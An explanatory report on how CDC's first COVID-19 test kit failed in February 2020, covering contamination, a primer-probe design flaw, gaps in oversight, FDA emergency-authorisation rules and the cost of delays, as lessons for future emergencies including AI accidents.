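# Why standing preparedness agencies fail in the crisis they were built for

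## What preparedness agencies are for and how their failures are studied

A standing preparedness agency is a permanent public body whose duties include detecting a rare emergency and responding to it. National disease control agencies are the most familiar examples. Governments pay for them through quiet years because nobody can train virologists, equip laboratories and write emergency laws in the few weeks that a new epidemic allows. But because emergencies are rare, neither an agency's staff nor the legislators who fund it learn in ordinary times whether it can still handle one. Several admired agencies did badly when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. Biosecurity researchers had ranked the United States the best-prepared country in the world, as Schiff and Mallinson point out in *Trumping the Centers for Disease Control* (2023), yet by October 2021 more than 700,000 Americans had died. Governments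 now face the question of whether the bodies responsible for a fast-moving accident involving artificial intelligence (AI) could handle one.

An agency must complete four steps to change the course of an emergency. It detects that something unusual is happening, assesses how bad it could get, authorises a response, and then acts or gets others to act. Authorising a response means that someone with the power to do so gives the approval, or sign-off, that an alert, test or order needs before it can leave the agency.

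The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), require much the same sequence. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the text with that year's amendments. According to WHO, the amended text now applies to 182 of the treaty's 196 member states. Local health services must be able to detect illness or death above the level expected for the time and place. National authorities must assess every urgent report within 48 hours, and notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event could become an international emergency. They must also keep a direct link, day and night, to senior officials who can approve control measures. The regulations call for this approval to happen "rapidly" but set no deadline in hours.

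An agency can have a plan for these steps without being able to carry them out. Its capability is what it can do now, with its present staff, equipment, powers and procedures, and the simplest way to measure that is to count the days it takes to act. The 7-1-7 target, for example, allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the health authorities, and seven days to complete a list of early response actions such as laboratory confirmation and warnings to the public. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Eleven events met all three limits. Notification was on time for 29 events, but the response was on time for only 20. The target has no separate limit for sign-off, so a week spent waiting for approval shows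 up as a slow response. Bochner and colleagues argue that the usual preparedness scores count what a country possesses and miss how its systems work under strain, which would help to explain how a country at the top of the rankings could do so poorly.

### The American agencies

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the federal response to a health emergency, and its Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, can declare one. Two of its agencies do most of the work when a new disease appears.

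The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks diseases, advises doctors and the public, and usually develops the first test for a new pathogen. The government founded it in Atlanta in 1946 to rid the American South of malaria. Schiff and Mallinson put its staff at about 11,000, only six of them political appointees, and its 2020 budget at $8.1 billion. CDC has no legal power to make a state impose a lockdown, require masks or run tests, and it cannot shift money among its 200 or so budget lines when priorities change.

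The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which tests, drugs and vaccines may go on the market. In an emergency, once the HHS Secretary has declared that circumstances justify it, FDA can grant an emergency use authorization (EUA), which allows the use of an unapproved product on less evidence than normal approval requires. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the department's independent watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, gives the EUA standard as a reasonable belief that the product may be effective, and the standard for ordinary approval as a reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

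State and local governments run the public health laboratories, which test samples for disease control. Each laboratory must verify a new CDC test on site before using it on patients. A second watchdog review, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), notes that CDC's own clinical laboratory was the only one in the country that could test human samples for COVID-19 until the state laboratories could verify the test. Commercial firms normally take over when mass testing is needed. The four steps are therefore split among several organisations. CDC does most of the detecting and assessing, the Secretary and FDA sign off on tests, and the states, which CDC can advise but not command, do much of the acting.

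### From 31 December 2019 to mid-March 2020

The dates below come from the inspector general's reviews and from the law professor Nancy Knauer, in *The Federal Response to COVID-19* (2022).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | CDC learns of human cases in China |
| 3 January 2020 | CDC's director, Robert Redfield, alerts the HHS Secretary, Alex Azar |
| 8 January | CDC issues its first public alert |
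| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people; CDC confirms the first US case, in Washington State |
| 30 January | CDC confirms the first person-to-person infection inside the United States |
| 31 January | Azar declares a public health emergency |
| 4 February | FDA authorises CDC's test |
| 26 February | FDA lets laboratories run the test without a faulty component; the United States now has community transmission (spread with no traceable source) |
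| 29 February | FDA lets qualified laboratories start using their own tests before it has reviewed them |
| 11 March | WHO declares a pandemic |
| Mid-March | CDC publishes social distancing guidelines |

CDC knew about the foreign outbreak almost at once but was much slower to detect the virus at home. Knauer records that later testing moved the first known American death back to 6 February, three weeks before officials thought anyone had died. The political scientist Erik Dahl, writing in Just Security, cites a Senate committee's finding that CDC's surveillance missed at least half of the cases entering the country in January and February. Officials lacked situational awareness, an up-to-date shared picture of where the threat was and how fast it was growing.

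### What a delay costs

Early in an epidemic each case leads to several more, and the total grows by the same proportion every day. If cases grow at a constant rate r, the doubling time d is ln 2 / r, the relation given in *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China*. Over T days, cases then multiply by e^(rT), which is the same as

2^(T/d)

The review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* collected 11 studies whose mean estimates of d, the doubling time of COVID-19, ranged from 2.3 to 7.4 days. For the United States, *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2* fitted a curve to deaths between 5 March and 1 April 2020 and estimated a growth rate of 0.23 a day, which gives a doubling time of 3.01 days.

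FDA authorised CDC's test on 4 February and decided on 26 February, 22 days later, to let laboratories work around the fault in it. If cases double every 3 days, they multiply by about 160 over that period. If they double every 6 days, they multiply by about 13. The extremes of the published range for the doubling time give roughly 760 and 8. Changing the estimate from 3 days to 6 reduces the result more than tenfold, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for the effect of a delay.

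The formula also implies that the effects of delays at different steps multiply. With a doubling time of 3 days, a week lost in assessment multiplies cases by five, and another week lost waiting for sign-off raises the factor to 25. Each day of delay increases cases by 26 per cent, at whichever step it occurs.

All of this assumes that nothing else slows the spread, but *State-level variation of initial COVID-19 dynamics in the United States* describes exponential growth in American cases, especially from 29 February, that was already slowing by the middle of March. Case counts also rise when testing expands, so their doubling time tracks transmission only if the share of infections that gets reported stays the same. Neither the factor of 160 nor the factor of 13 estimates the harm that CDC, FDA or anyone else caused. Some laboratories, including CDC's, kept testing throughout those 22 days.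 Estimating that harm would require knowing what states, hospitals and ordinary people would have done with more test results in February, which nobody knows.

### Reviews and their limits

Most public knowledge of these failures comes from official reviews, and what a review finds depends a good deal on its method. An auditor compares what an agency did with a written standard. For its 2023 audit of CDC's test, the inspector general's office used the federal standards for internal control, which cover matters such as written procedures and the division of duties. The auditors interviewed staff and read emails and draft policies from the first three months of 2020. They found weaknesses that "may have contributed" to the failure, but they did not evaluate CDC's scientific decisions. An audit of this type tends to find missing procedures because it checks for them. The auditors' wording leaves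 open whether better procedures would have prevented the failure.

Auditors also track whether agencies follow their recommendations. In May 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had 35 priority recommendations to HHS still open. They covered seven areas, including leadership of emergency preparedness and response.

An inspector general's report can be an evaluation rather than an audit. The 2022 review of FDA, for example, evaluated how a policy had worked and relied on interviews and a survey. The office emailed 967 addresses and received responses from 237 test developers, whose answers it did not treat as representative. It also did not independently verify the data FDA supplied.

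A public inquiry has a wider remit. In Britain and Canada, the government can appoint a chair from outside the agency and give them legal power to summon witnesses and documents, and the chair may criticise ministers as well as officials. In the United States, congressional committees do a similar job, but their members are politicians. Witnesses also have a stake in the findings. Nicole Lurie ran preparedness and response at HHS from 2009 to 2017, and in *Prepared Testimony of Nicole Lurie, MD, MSPH* (2021) she told a Senate committee that the Trump administration's leadership had failed. Few people knew the system better, but she was comparing her successors' record with her own.

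Agencies also review their own failures. CDC issued an analysis of the root cause of its test failure on 24 March 2020, and the HHS lawyers issued theirs in June. Both were still nonpublic when the inspector general cited them in 2023, so outsiders had to rely on the auditors' account. An agency that reviews itself has the best access to the facts but also an interest in the result. The 7-1-7 study has the same conflict of interest, because the officials responsible for each response supplied the dates and named the causes of delay.

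Hindsight affects every kind of review. In January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, warned in an annual threat assessment that the country was vulnerable to a large outbreak of contagious disease. Knauer cites the warning as evidence that the pandemic was widely foreseen. Dahl draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same assessment, because Coats also warned of cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, rivalry between great powers and much else, and an official who wanted to act would not have known where to start. Dahl argues that such general warnings rarely lead to action, and that the US lacked a specific warning about the actual virus, delivered early enough to people willing to listen. His reading seems fairer for 2019, but it does much less to excuse the response in February 2020, when the specific threat had a name and there were confirmed American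 cases.

Reviewers also tend to study failures, but a weakness that was equally present in successful responses cannot explain a failure. Schiff and Mallinson tried to correct for this by comparing CDC's response to COVID-19 with its responses to H1N1 influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, both of which they judge largely successful. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Ebola was a known disease that hardly spread in the United States, and they left out the early AIDS epidemic, another CDC failure, because of the moral arguments around it. Counting every event is a better remedy where the records allow it. In Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covered all 1,435 events that met the national threshold between January 2024 and June 2025, and found that half of them met the full 7-1-7 target.

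### Three rival explanations

Reviewers of the American response agree on much of what happened but disagree about why. Some stress that the agencies had too little capability. Lurie describes "repeated cycles of panic and neglect", in which money arrives after an emergency and dwindles before the next. Funding for the federal programme that prepares hospitals fell by half over 16 years from its peak in 2002, and the government ended a contract for a high-speed mask production line with no obvious replacement. This kind of loss between emergencies, through unfilled posts, expired stock, lapsed contracts or lack of practice, is called capability decay. However, CDC's total budget grew by 68 per cent between 1999 and 2020. Parts of a budget can shrink while the total grows, but "underfunded" is too simple a description of the agency as a whole.

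Schiff and Mallinson instead blame bad organisation. They describe offices that worked in silos, scientists who waited for published literature on a virus too new to have any, and an agency that failed to work with the FDA to bring university laboratories into testing. If they are right, extra money would have gone through the same slow channels.

Knauer blames political decisions. She argues that the government had hundreds of pages of pandemic plans and chose not to follow them, so nobody can say whether the plans would have worked. Lurie also faults the leadership and adds that the legal powers were sufficient, since earlier administrations had used them to manage H1N1 and Ebola. Knauer acknowledges that CDC and HHS took many of the prescribed steps in January, and that the country had not met its own preparedness goals when the virus arrived.

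Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the dates of events help to tell the explanations apart. According to Schiff and Mallinson, the White House began to exert more control over CDC's public messages after 25 February 2020, when a senior CDC scientist, Nancy Messonnier, warned of the threat and President Trump threatened to fire her. State laboratories had reported the faulty test kits two weeks earlier, so that interference cannot have caused the fault. The agency's trouble with public guidance also continued under the next president. In 2021, under a new director, CDC drew wide criticism for being slow to change its mask advice for vaccinated people and then changing it without warning. Agencies in Canada and the United Kingdom, which answered to other governments, struggled too.

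## The CDC test kit that failed in February 2020

On 7 January 2020, a week after CDC learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, one of its directors asked the lead scientist of the Respiratory Virus Diagnostic laboratory, a small research laboratory, to plan a test for the new virus. CDC gives this kind of work to whichever laboratory already handles that family of viruses, and this one handled coronaviruses, chiefly those that cause SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome). By 2020 there had been no known case of SARS since 2004, and MERS occurs mainly in the Middle East. The laboratory had two or three scientists and $200,000 to $300,000 a year, according to the October 2023 audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, while CDC's total budget was at least 27,000 times as large.

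The laboratory did research and had no written procedures for developing or manufacturing a kit. Neither of CDC's two emergency plans, one for a response led by a single centre and one for an agency-wide response, covered this work. CDC's influenza laboratory did have the skills, because it produces a flu test every year. The lead scientist, Stephen Lindstrom, had once managed test development there, and in 2009 his team produced a test for H1N1 influenza in record time, according to an investigation BuzzFeed News published in December 2021. He started from the influenza laboratory's manufacturing procedures, but much of their content applied only to influenza and to that laboratory.

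Lindstrom presented his plan on 15 January and told the centre's managers that he needed about 20 more people, mostly from the influenza division, with experience in manufacturing, quality control, regulatory applications and project management. He received about 13, some of them part-time, from various parts of CDC. The agency had no process for a surge, the rapid transfer of people, space and money to an emergency task. Staff recalled Lindstrom phoning other offices and pleading for help. Some offices refused, and his colleagues believed they were trying to "keep their own teams together". BuzzFeed News reported that dozens of borrowed technicians crowded into the laboratory's few rooms after 20 January, but that figure may include people who came to test patient samples.

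As a result, Lindstrom managed the project, worked on every stage of it, and had to find the fault when the kits failed. Auditors normally want different people to make a product, check it and approve its release. Nobody can know whether seven more staff would have prevented the failure, but Lindstrom's success in 2009 suggests that more support might have helped. He had an established production system behind him then, although his team was also working on a type of virus that CDC tests for every year.

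### How the test works

The kit used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. A technician extracts genetic material from a patient's swab, and an enzyme converts any viral RNA into DNA. Two short strands of synthetic DNA, called primers, attach to opposite ends of the chosen stretch, and a second enzyme copies what lies between them. A machine heats and cools the mixture repeatedly, and each cycle can double the number of copies.

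A third short strand, the probe, attaches between the primers. It carries a dye and another molecule that suppresses the dye's light. When the enzyme copies the stretch, it cuts the probe, the dye separates from the suppressor, and the mixture glows. A component of the kit counted as positive if the glow crossed a set threshold in fewer than 40 cycles. Perfect doubling for 40 cycles would turn one molecule into 2^40, or about a trillion. The method can therefore detect a trace of virus in a patient, but a trace of stray viral material in the reagents (the primers and probes) will also produce a positive result.

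The CDC's kit tested for three stretches of one viral gene, called N1, N2 and N3. The N1 and N2 reagents matched only the new virus. N3 matched a stretch shared by SARS-like coronaviruses, and the designers included it so that the test would still work if the new virus mutated elsewhere. If a sample tested positive for only one or two of the three, the result was inconclusive and the laboratory had to repeat the test.

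To verify a kit, a laboratory runs it on two controls. The positive control contains copies of the viral stretches and should always glow. The negative control, usually purified water, should never glow.

### Making the kits

Three CDC laboratories designed and made the test kit. A core laboratory, which makes materials to order for the rest of the agency, manufactured the primers and probes. Lindstrom's laboratory designed the test, combined the reagents in bulk and checked their quality. A third laboratory put the reagents into vials, dried them and packed the boxes.

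CDC had the virus's genetic sequence, which China published on 10 January, but no sample of the virus, so it needed synthetic viral material to check the test. According to the inspector general, outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks. The HHS Office of the General Counsel's *Summary of the Findings* (2020), based on interviews with nine CDC employees and contractors, puts the wait at up to 10 days. Lindstrom's laboratory therefore asked the core laboratory to make the viral material as well as the reagents.

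The core laboratory did not normally make test reagents and viral material at the same time in the same space, because stray viral material in the reagents would produce false positives. Its staff refused at first and then agreed. They used separate machines in separate rooms, moved the work in one direction only, and skipped their usual quality check on the viral material to reduce the chance of it spreading. The auditors write that Lindstrom's laboratory insisted, but Lindstrom told investigators for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) that the core laboratory did not work for him, and that he had said only that he would not object if its staff understood the risk and felt comfortable with it.

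The decision saved time. CDC completed a version of the test for its own use on 16 January and used it to confirm the first American case within a week. Waiting 10 days or more would probably have left the agency with no checked test when that patient's sample arrived. But the core laboratory did not start on the reagents for the kits until about 23 January, and a plan prepared in advance could have named another laboratory, on the campus or in industry, to make the viral material. The CDC Advisory Committee to the Director's *Review of the Shortcomings of CDC's First COVID-19 Test* (2023), by a group of 12 outside experts, makes this argument. The danger was also familiar, since BuzzFeed News reported that CDC's 2012 MERS test was contaminated at first, after the agency made reagents and controls in one place.

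### Four sets of procedures and a failed check

The laboratories kept their documents in computer systems that did not work together. Lindstrom's division used one system, and he got permission to use the influenza division's as well because it could handle manufacturing records. CDC officials expected to merge the two sets of records when the kit was finished. Until then, staff could not tell which procedures were drafts, obsolete or current.

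The auditors counted about four versions of the quality control procedures. CDC used one to check the small first batch and put a second in its application to FDA. A third went to the office that approves tests for CDC's own clinical laboratory. The fourth, which was inaccurate, went to the state laboratories as instructions for verifying the kit.

CDC had a quality manual for its infectious disease laboratories, dated October 2013, but the manual set no deadline for following it. The respiratory diseases centre wrote its own in September 2019 and gave its laboratories until June 2023 to follow it. Lindstrom's laboratory had not yet put a quality management system in place when the virus arrived. CDC told the auditors that cost was the main obstacle.

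Staff at the third laboratory assembled the final kits on 1 February and learned that the boxes would go to CDC's distribution service the next day, before the final quality checks. The lawyers thought time pressure may have kept staff from noticing the anomalies in their data. CDC staff told the auditors that they faced daily pressure from every level of the agency's leadership and worked around the clock while colleagues elsewhere showed little urgency.

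According to NPR's *CDC Report* (2020), which drew on CDC's unreleased root-cause analysis, staff used the wrong procedure in their first round of checks on the test kits. On 6 February they used the correct one and found that 33 per cent of kits failed. The distribution service began shipping kits to the states that same day, and CDC neither recalled them nor warned the laboratories.

Lindstrom disputes the significance of that result. He told Senate investigators that the check produced a single false positive in N3, that he could not reproduce it in five further attempts, and that the kit met all the acceptance criteria. CDC had set no maximum failure rate for releasing a kit, so the decision fell to him, officials told NPR. The Advisory Committee's review reports one failure in three kits. If staff tested only three, the true failure rate could have been anywhere from about 1 per cent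 to about 91 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). With so uncertain a result, it would have been sensible to test more kits before releasing any, and a pass mark set in advance would have made that step hard to skip.

FDA's review could not have caught the problem. CDC had applied for authorisation on 3 February with data from the test it used in Atlanta, and FDA assesses a test's accuracy rather than the quality of each batch.

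### Who was overseeing the science

CDC managed the first two weeks through an incident management system, a temporary chain of command with assigned roles that replaces normal reporting lines in an emergency. The respiratory diseases centre set one up on 7 January. Lindstrom normally reported to a laboratory supervisor, but under this system that supervisor dealt only with administration.

Nobody took over the supervisor's scientific role. Lindstrom's plan of 15 January contained no milestones that managers could have used to spot a setback. He told the Senate investigators that his superiors approved it, but the centre could not show the auditors any record of that. The centre's leaders received regular updates, and the messages the auditors saw concerned timelines and the need for speed. The leaders said they trusted the people building the test because most of the leadership were not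 scientists.

On 20 January the centre asked CDC to take over the response, and the agency-wide system began work the next day. This made far more people available, and CDC activated a laboratory task force. The task force relayed progress reports and expected completion dates between Lindstrom's scientists and CDC's leadership but, according to its leader, took no part in scientific decisions about the kit. The agency-wide plan assigned people to logistics, communications, finance and many other functions, but assigned nobody to check whether the kit was sound. CDC told the auditors that it was not used to emergencies that depended on developing a test.

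The Advisory Committee's experts also found that the incident management system did not include the core laboratory, so the three laboratories never had a common leader. The official in charge of the laboratory response said that she had no power to oversee test development. She and her colleagues did not quickly learn of the complaints that state laboratories sent to Lindstrom's team, and did not hear about the failed quality check for months. Lindstrom reportedly went through his usual superiors or straight to senior leaders.

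CDC's incident management system, which was meant to clarify responsibility, made it less clear. It took the usual supervisor out of the scientific work and put the laboratory under people who could ask when the kit would be ready but had no way to judge whether it worked. The experts add that state and private laboratories might have started on their own tests sooner if CDC's leaders had known how serious the trouble was and told them.

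### What went wrong in N1 and N3

Nebraska's public health laboratory made the first complaint on 8 February. Within days, other laboratories reported that their reagents also glowed when mixed with plain water. BuzzFeed News quotes interview notes in which Lindstrom said that N3 had failed in 36 of the 48 laboratories that tried it. Fewer reported trouble with N1. By the end of the following week, only nine state or city laboratories had verified the kit. The Advisory Committee's experts write that CDC apparently suggested at first that the laboratories' own quality systems might be to blame.

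These on-site checks were the only safeguard that worked. The laboratories that found the fault did not use the kits on patients, so no patient received a wrong result.

CDC published its explanation in December 2021. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran the N1 and N3 reagents on dozens of samples of plain water and counted how often they fluoresced. They compared reagents from the first lot of kits with ones CDC had made earlier while checking the design and, for N3, with a commercial supplier's. They left out N2, which nobody had complained about.

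| Source of the reagents | False positives, N1 | False positives, N3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, made before the kits | 0% | 0.5–2% |
| CDC, first lot of kits | 2% | 97% |
| Commercial supplier | Not tested | 0.5–2% |

They then sequenced whatever the reaction had copied. In the N1 samples that glowed, about a third of the sequences matched the viral target except at four positions. Around the time it made the kits, CDC had also made a synthetic template (an artificial piece of viral material) with exactly those four differences. This template had contaminated the N1 reagents. Later lots did not have the problem.

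The N3 samples contained no template. The end of the N3 probe is complementary to the end of one N3 primer, so the two can stick together. The enzyme then copies the joined strands as if they were viral material, and the dye lights up with no virus present. Lee and colleagues found these joined strands in N3 reagents from all three sources and concluded that the design was at fault. CDC told the Advisory Committee's experts that commonly used computer models could have predicted the problem, and CDC had no evidence that laboratory experts had formally reviewed the design.

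A design flaw explains why N3 failed regardless of manufacturer, but not why the failure rate was about 50 times higher in CDC's kits than in the commercial version. Lee and colleagues found that false positives increased as reagents aged, and they suspect that storing the materials together and repeatedly freezing and thawing them made the problem worse. But the kits were less than three weeks old when state laboratories rejected them, so aging can account for only part of the difference. The researchers say they do not know what causes the variation.

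### The dispute over the cause

CDC gave its account nearly two years after the failure, contradicting earlier accounts, including its own. At an emergency meeting on 10 February 2020, staff first worked on the hypothesis that making viral material and reagents together had contaminated the core laboratory, according to interview notes obtained by BuzzFeed News. Workers took apart and sterilised equipment in two of the laboratory's rooms on 16 and 17 February.

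FDA then sent Timothy Stenzel, its head of diagnostic tests, to Atlanta. He arrived on Saturday 22 February, but security guards turned him away because it was the weekend. He got in on Sunday, after his complaints reached CDC's director. Stenzel found the core laboratory clean and Lindstrom's laboratory messy. At a meeting on 25 February, Lindstrom sketched his laboratory's workflow on a whiteboard, and Stenzel concluded that staff had handled patient samples and viral material in the main room, then carried traces into the smaller rooms where they prepared reagents. He blamed contamination for the failures of both N1 and N3, which implied that the design was sound. HHS officials likewise told NPR that nothing was intrinsically wrong with the test. Several CDC staff disputed Stenzel's description of Lindstrom's laboratory. One former official recalled empty, washed beakers on a counter,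 which broke protocol but did not make the laboratory dirty.

The HHS lawyers sided with Stenzel in June 2020. In a three-page public summary, they named Lindstrom's laboratory as the likely source and called contamination at the core laboratory "highly, if not extremely, unlikely". They reasoned that Lindstrom's staff had already used viral material several times when they handled the bulk reagents, and that false positives appeared only after that stage. CDC found no contamination when it retested the bulk material from the core laboratory. The lawyers acknowledged that they had not examined the laboratory's layout and practices in depth, because it had stopped making kits by the time they visited. They also blamed contamination for the N3 fault, which the later sequencing did not support.

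CDC's published position on N3 also changed. In August 2020, *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* described all three components as sensitive and specific, and reported that CDC had dropped N3 to speed up manufacturing. CDC scientists had checked 2,437 specimens and found that N1 and N2 alone gave the same positive and negative results as all three components. The paper gave a good reason for leaving N3 out of later kits but did not explain why N3 had failed in the first ones. BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* (2021) noted that N3 was still being sold to testing firms, with no warning from CDC, when the design flaw became public.

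BuzzFeed News had by then challenged the claim that the small laboratory was to blame. Three days after the lawyers released their summary, a CDC laboratory official wrote to the agency's leaders that the summary contained false statements and that genetic results pointed to viral material from the core laboratory. The N1 fault had also disappeared after workers cleaned the core laboratory's rooms.

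This evidence is weaker than it looks. The genetic signature shows who made the contaminating material, but the core laboratory had delivered that material to Lindstrom's laboratory in January, so both laboratories had it. The improvement after the cleaning is also ambiguous, because CDC moved some of the work to private manufacturers in the same weeks.

The case against Lindstrom's laboratory has a similar gap. Lee and colleagues place the contamination there, during the first quality checks on the bulk reagents, partly because the earlier CDC reagents were clean. But the core laboratory made the first test reagents between about 10 and 13 January, before it made any viral material. If the clean samples came from that batch, they are weak evidence about conditions in the core laboratory later that month. Lee and colleagues all worked at CDC, and one of them, Jan Pohl, was the core laboratory's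 chief, according to BuzzFeed News. This is a reason for caution about where they place the contamination, though it does not undermine the sequencing.

Geoffrey Baird, a laboratory medicine specialist at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that chemical analysis probably cannot settle which laboratory introduced the template. The Advisory Committee's experts decided not to pursue the question because they thought the policy lessons were much the same either way. They did judge CDC's explanation of N3's failure more consistent with the evidence than Lindstrom's view that N3 was well designed but ruined by contamination.

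By late 2020 Lindstrom had left the laboratory, and CDC had removed the leadership of the division above it. He filed complaints alleging scientific fraud and whistleblower retaliation. In May 2022 the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such complaints by federal employees, found that CDC could support its decision to reassign him and that the other actions he complained about were not prohibited.

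### CDC's defence and what it has changed

CDC stresses that it succeeded in the end. It shipped the first kits within four weeks of China publishing the genetic sequence and had a working replacement out by 28 February, seven weeks after publication. The agency told the auditors that it had never produced a kit so fast, even for Ebola and Zika, where it had decades of experience, and it credited advances in molecular technology. Lindstrom put the normal time for developing a test at three to four months. CDC also published its method on 24 January so that others could copy it, and laboratories used its kits for more than a year.

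CDC had plenty of scientific skill. Its replacement kit used two of the original three components, and a private manufacturer soon took over production. But in an epidemic, the replacement should be compared with a kit that worked the first time. During the three weeks between the two versions, no other laboratory in the country had permission to use its own test.

The HHS Office of Inspector General made six recommendations. CDC replied in August 2023 without accepting or rejecting them, and described what it had done or was planning. The office now lists all six as closed and implemented.

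| Recommendation | CDC's response | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Write policies for developing test kits, with roles and oversight | A laboratory quality plan; at least three scientists from outside the project review each test before it leaves CDC | 9 May 2024 |
| Make sure the emergency response framework deals with the audit's findings | An annex on running laboratories in an emergency | 9 May 2024 |
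| Document how to obtain staff and space, and separate duties | A new centre for laboratory systems; staff enrolled in advance for emergency roles | 9 May 2024 |
| Build effective oversight into the incident management system | A readiness office that reports to the director's office | 9 May 2024 |
| Adopt one document control system | An agency-wide electronic quality system | 17 January 2025 |
| Put quality management systems in all infectious disease laboratories and evaluate them | Outside reviews every two years | 17 January 2025 |

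The independent review of each test is probably the most valuable change, because it adds a scientific check that the incident management system lacked. By the end of 2021, CDC had already tried something similar with a combined test for influenza and COVID-19. Scientists from outside the design team approved the concept and verified the results, and CDC piloted the test in three public health laboratories before settling the design.

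The Advisory Committee's experts recommended more than the inspector general did. They found over 100 clinical laboratories scattered across CDC and recommended that a single senior leader oversee them all and report to the director. They also recommended that CDC both write and practise its plans for developing a test. The inspector general's six recommendations don't include an exercise, so CDC could satisfy them all without rehearsing the production of a kit for an unfamiliar virus.

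## One authorised test and no fallback

While most state laboratories waited for a working CDC kit, hospital and university laboratories did not have permission to use their own tests on patients. They would not normally have needed permission, but the rules for emergency use authorization (EUA), which exist to get unapproved products to patients sooner, required it.

### How a test gets emergency authorisation

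FDA could start granting EUAs for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020, when Azar made the declaration that the process requires. It can authorise a product that meets four conditions, which the HHS Office of Inspector General sets out in its September 2022 review:

1. The disease is serious or life-threatening, and the agent named in the Secretary's declaration causes it.
2. The scientific evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
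3. The evidence also makes it reasonable to believe that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

Test developers rely mainly on validation data, which show how often a test correctly identifies infected people (sensitivity) and uninfected people (specificity). For laboratory tests that detect the virus's genetic material, FDA recommended at least 95 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). A company's application for emergency use authorisation (EUA) runs to 100 or 200 pages, compared with about 2,000 for full approval.

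The fourth condition does not shut out other developers once CDC has a test, because an EUA is not an approval. GAO counted over 400 authorised tests and sampling kits by December 2021. CDC had a monopoly in February 2020 only because no other developer had yet completed the authorisation process.

Hospital laboratories often design, make and use tests entirely in-house. FDA long maintained that it could regulate these laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, but it chose not to enforce the rules for most of them, a practice known as enforcement discretion. It made an exception for emergencies. FDA officials told GAO that they had expected laboratories to obtain EUAs in six earlier emergencies, including H1N1 and Zika, because inaccurate tests can undermine a response.

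The declaration of 4 February lowered the standard of evidence for CDC and companies, but it also led FDA to demand applications from laboratories that would not normally have needed to submit them. In a 2024 draft guidance, FDA acknowledged that laboratories had offered their own tests early in past outbreaks, before any declaration. Many did not realise that a declaration changed what was required of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025). Because FDA had discretion over enforcement, it needed only a guidance document to lift the requirement on 29 February.

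### What FDA knew in February 2020

The inspector general's review gives dates for what FDA learned and what it did next.

| Date | What FDA learned | What FDA did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | CDC's application is complete | Authorised the test the next day |
| 10 February | Ten public health laboratories have trouble with N3 | Agreed with CDC that outside companies could make the kit or its faulty parts |
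| 12 February | 26 laboratories have trouble with N3 | Kept working with CDC on a fix |
| 15 February | Some laboratories also have trouble with N1; CDC is considering contingency plans | Kept working with CDC on a fix |
| 21 February | Only seven public health laboratories are using the test; CDC has not confirmed the cause of the fault | Sent an official to CDC |
| 24 February | The Association of Public Health Laboratories wants some members to be free to use their own tests | Joined CDC's regular calls with the association and began considering faster routes |
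| 26 February | CDC's data show that the test works without N3 | Let laboratories whose only trouble was with N3 leave it out |
| 29 February | New York State's test performs comparably to CDC's | Authorised New York's test; let other qualified laboratories start before review |

FDA reviewed tests quickly. It authorised CDC's test in one day and granted Roche the first EUA for a commercial test within 24 hours of the company's mid-March application, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*. Reviews in March 2020 took three days on average. Authorising CDC's test a day earlier, on 3 February, would have made almost no difference to what followed.

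It took much longer to discover how little testing was under way. FDA communicates with the developer of an authorised test, in this case CDC, and not with the laboratories that use it. It assumed that dozens of state and local laboratories were testing, and learned from news reports that they were not. CDC had sent kits to 115 public health and military laboratories. The 26 complaints did not show how many of the kits worked, because laboratories that had not complained might not have been testing. As late as 21 February, CDC assured FDA that the seven laboratories and its own facilities in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

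Eleven days passed between the first fault reports and that conversation. In 11 days, cases grow about 13-fold if they double every three days, and about 3.6-fold if they double every six. Daily calls to a sample of laboratories would have exposed the problem much sooner.

FDA had also relied on a single supplier, CDC. CDC is often the first American organisation to obtain samples of a new pathogen, which developers need to validate their tests, so FDA expected CDC's test to meet the country's needs in the early weeks. The federal government had no plan for what to do if that test failed, and no second supplier, method or authority ready to take over. South Korea, by contrast, brought commercial manufacturers into testing early.

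The two remedies FDA and CDC eventually used were fairly simple, and the agencies could have arranged both in January. FDA suggested that CDC add two contract manufacturers to its EUA. Their first kits went out on 27 February, and CDC's suppliers had released more than 10 million tests by the third week of March. New York State got its EUA by using CDC's design and data to show that its own test performed comparably.

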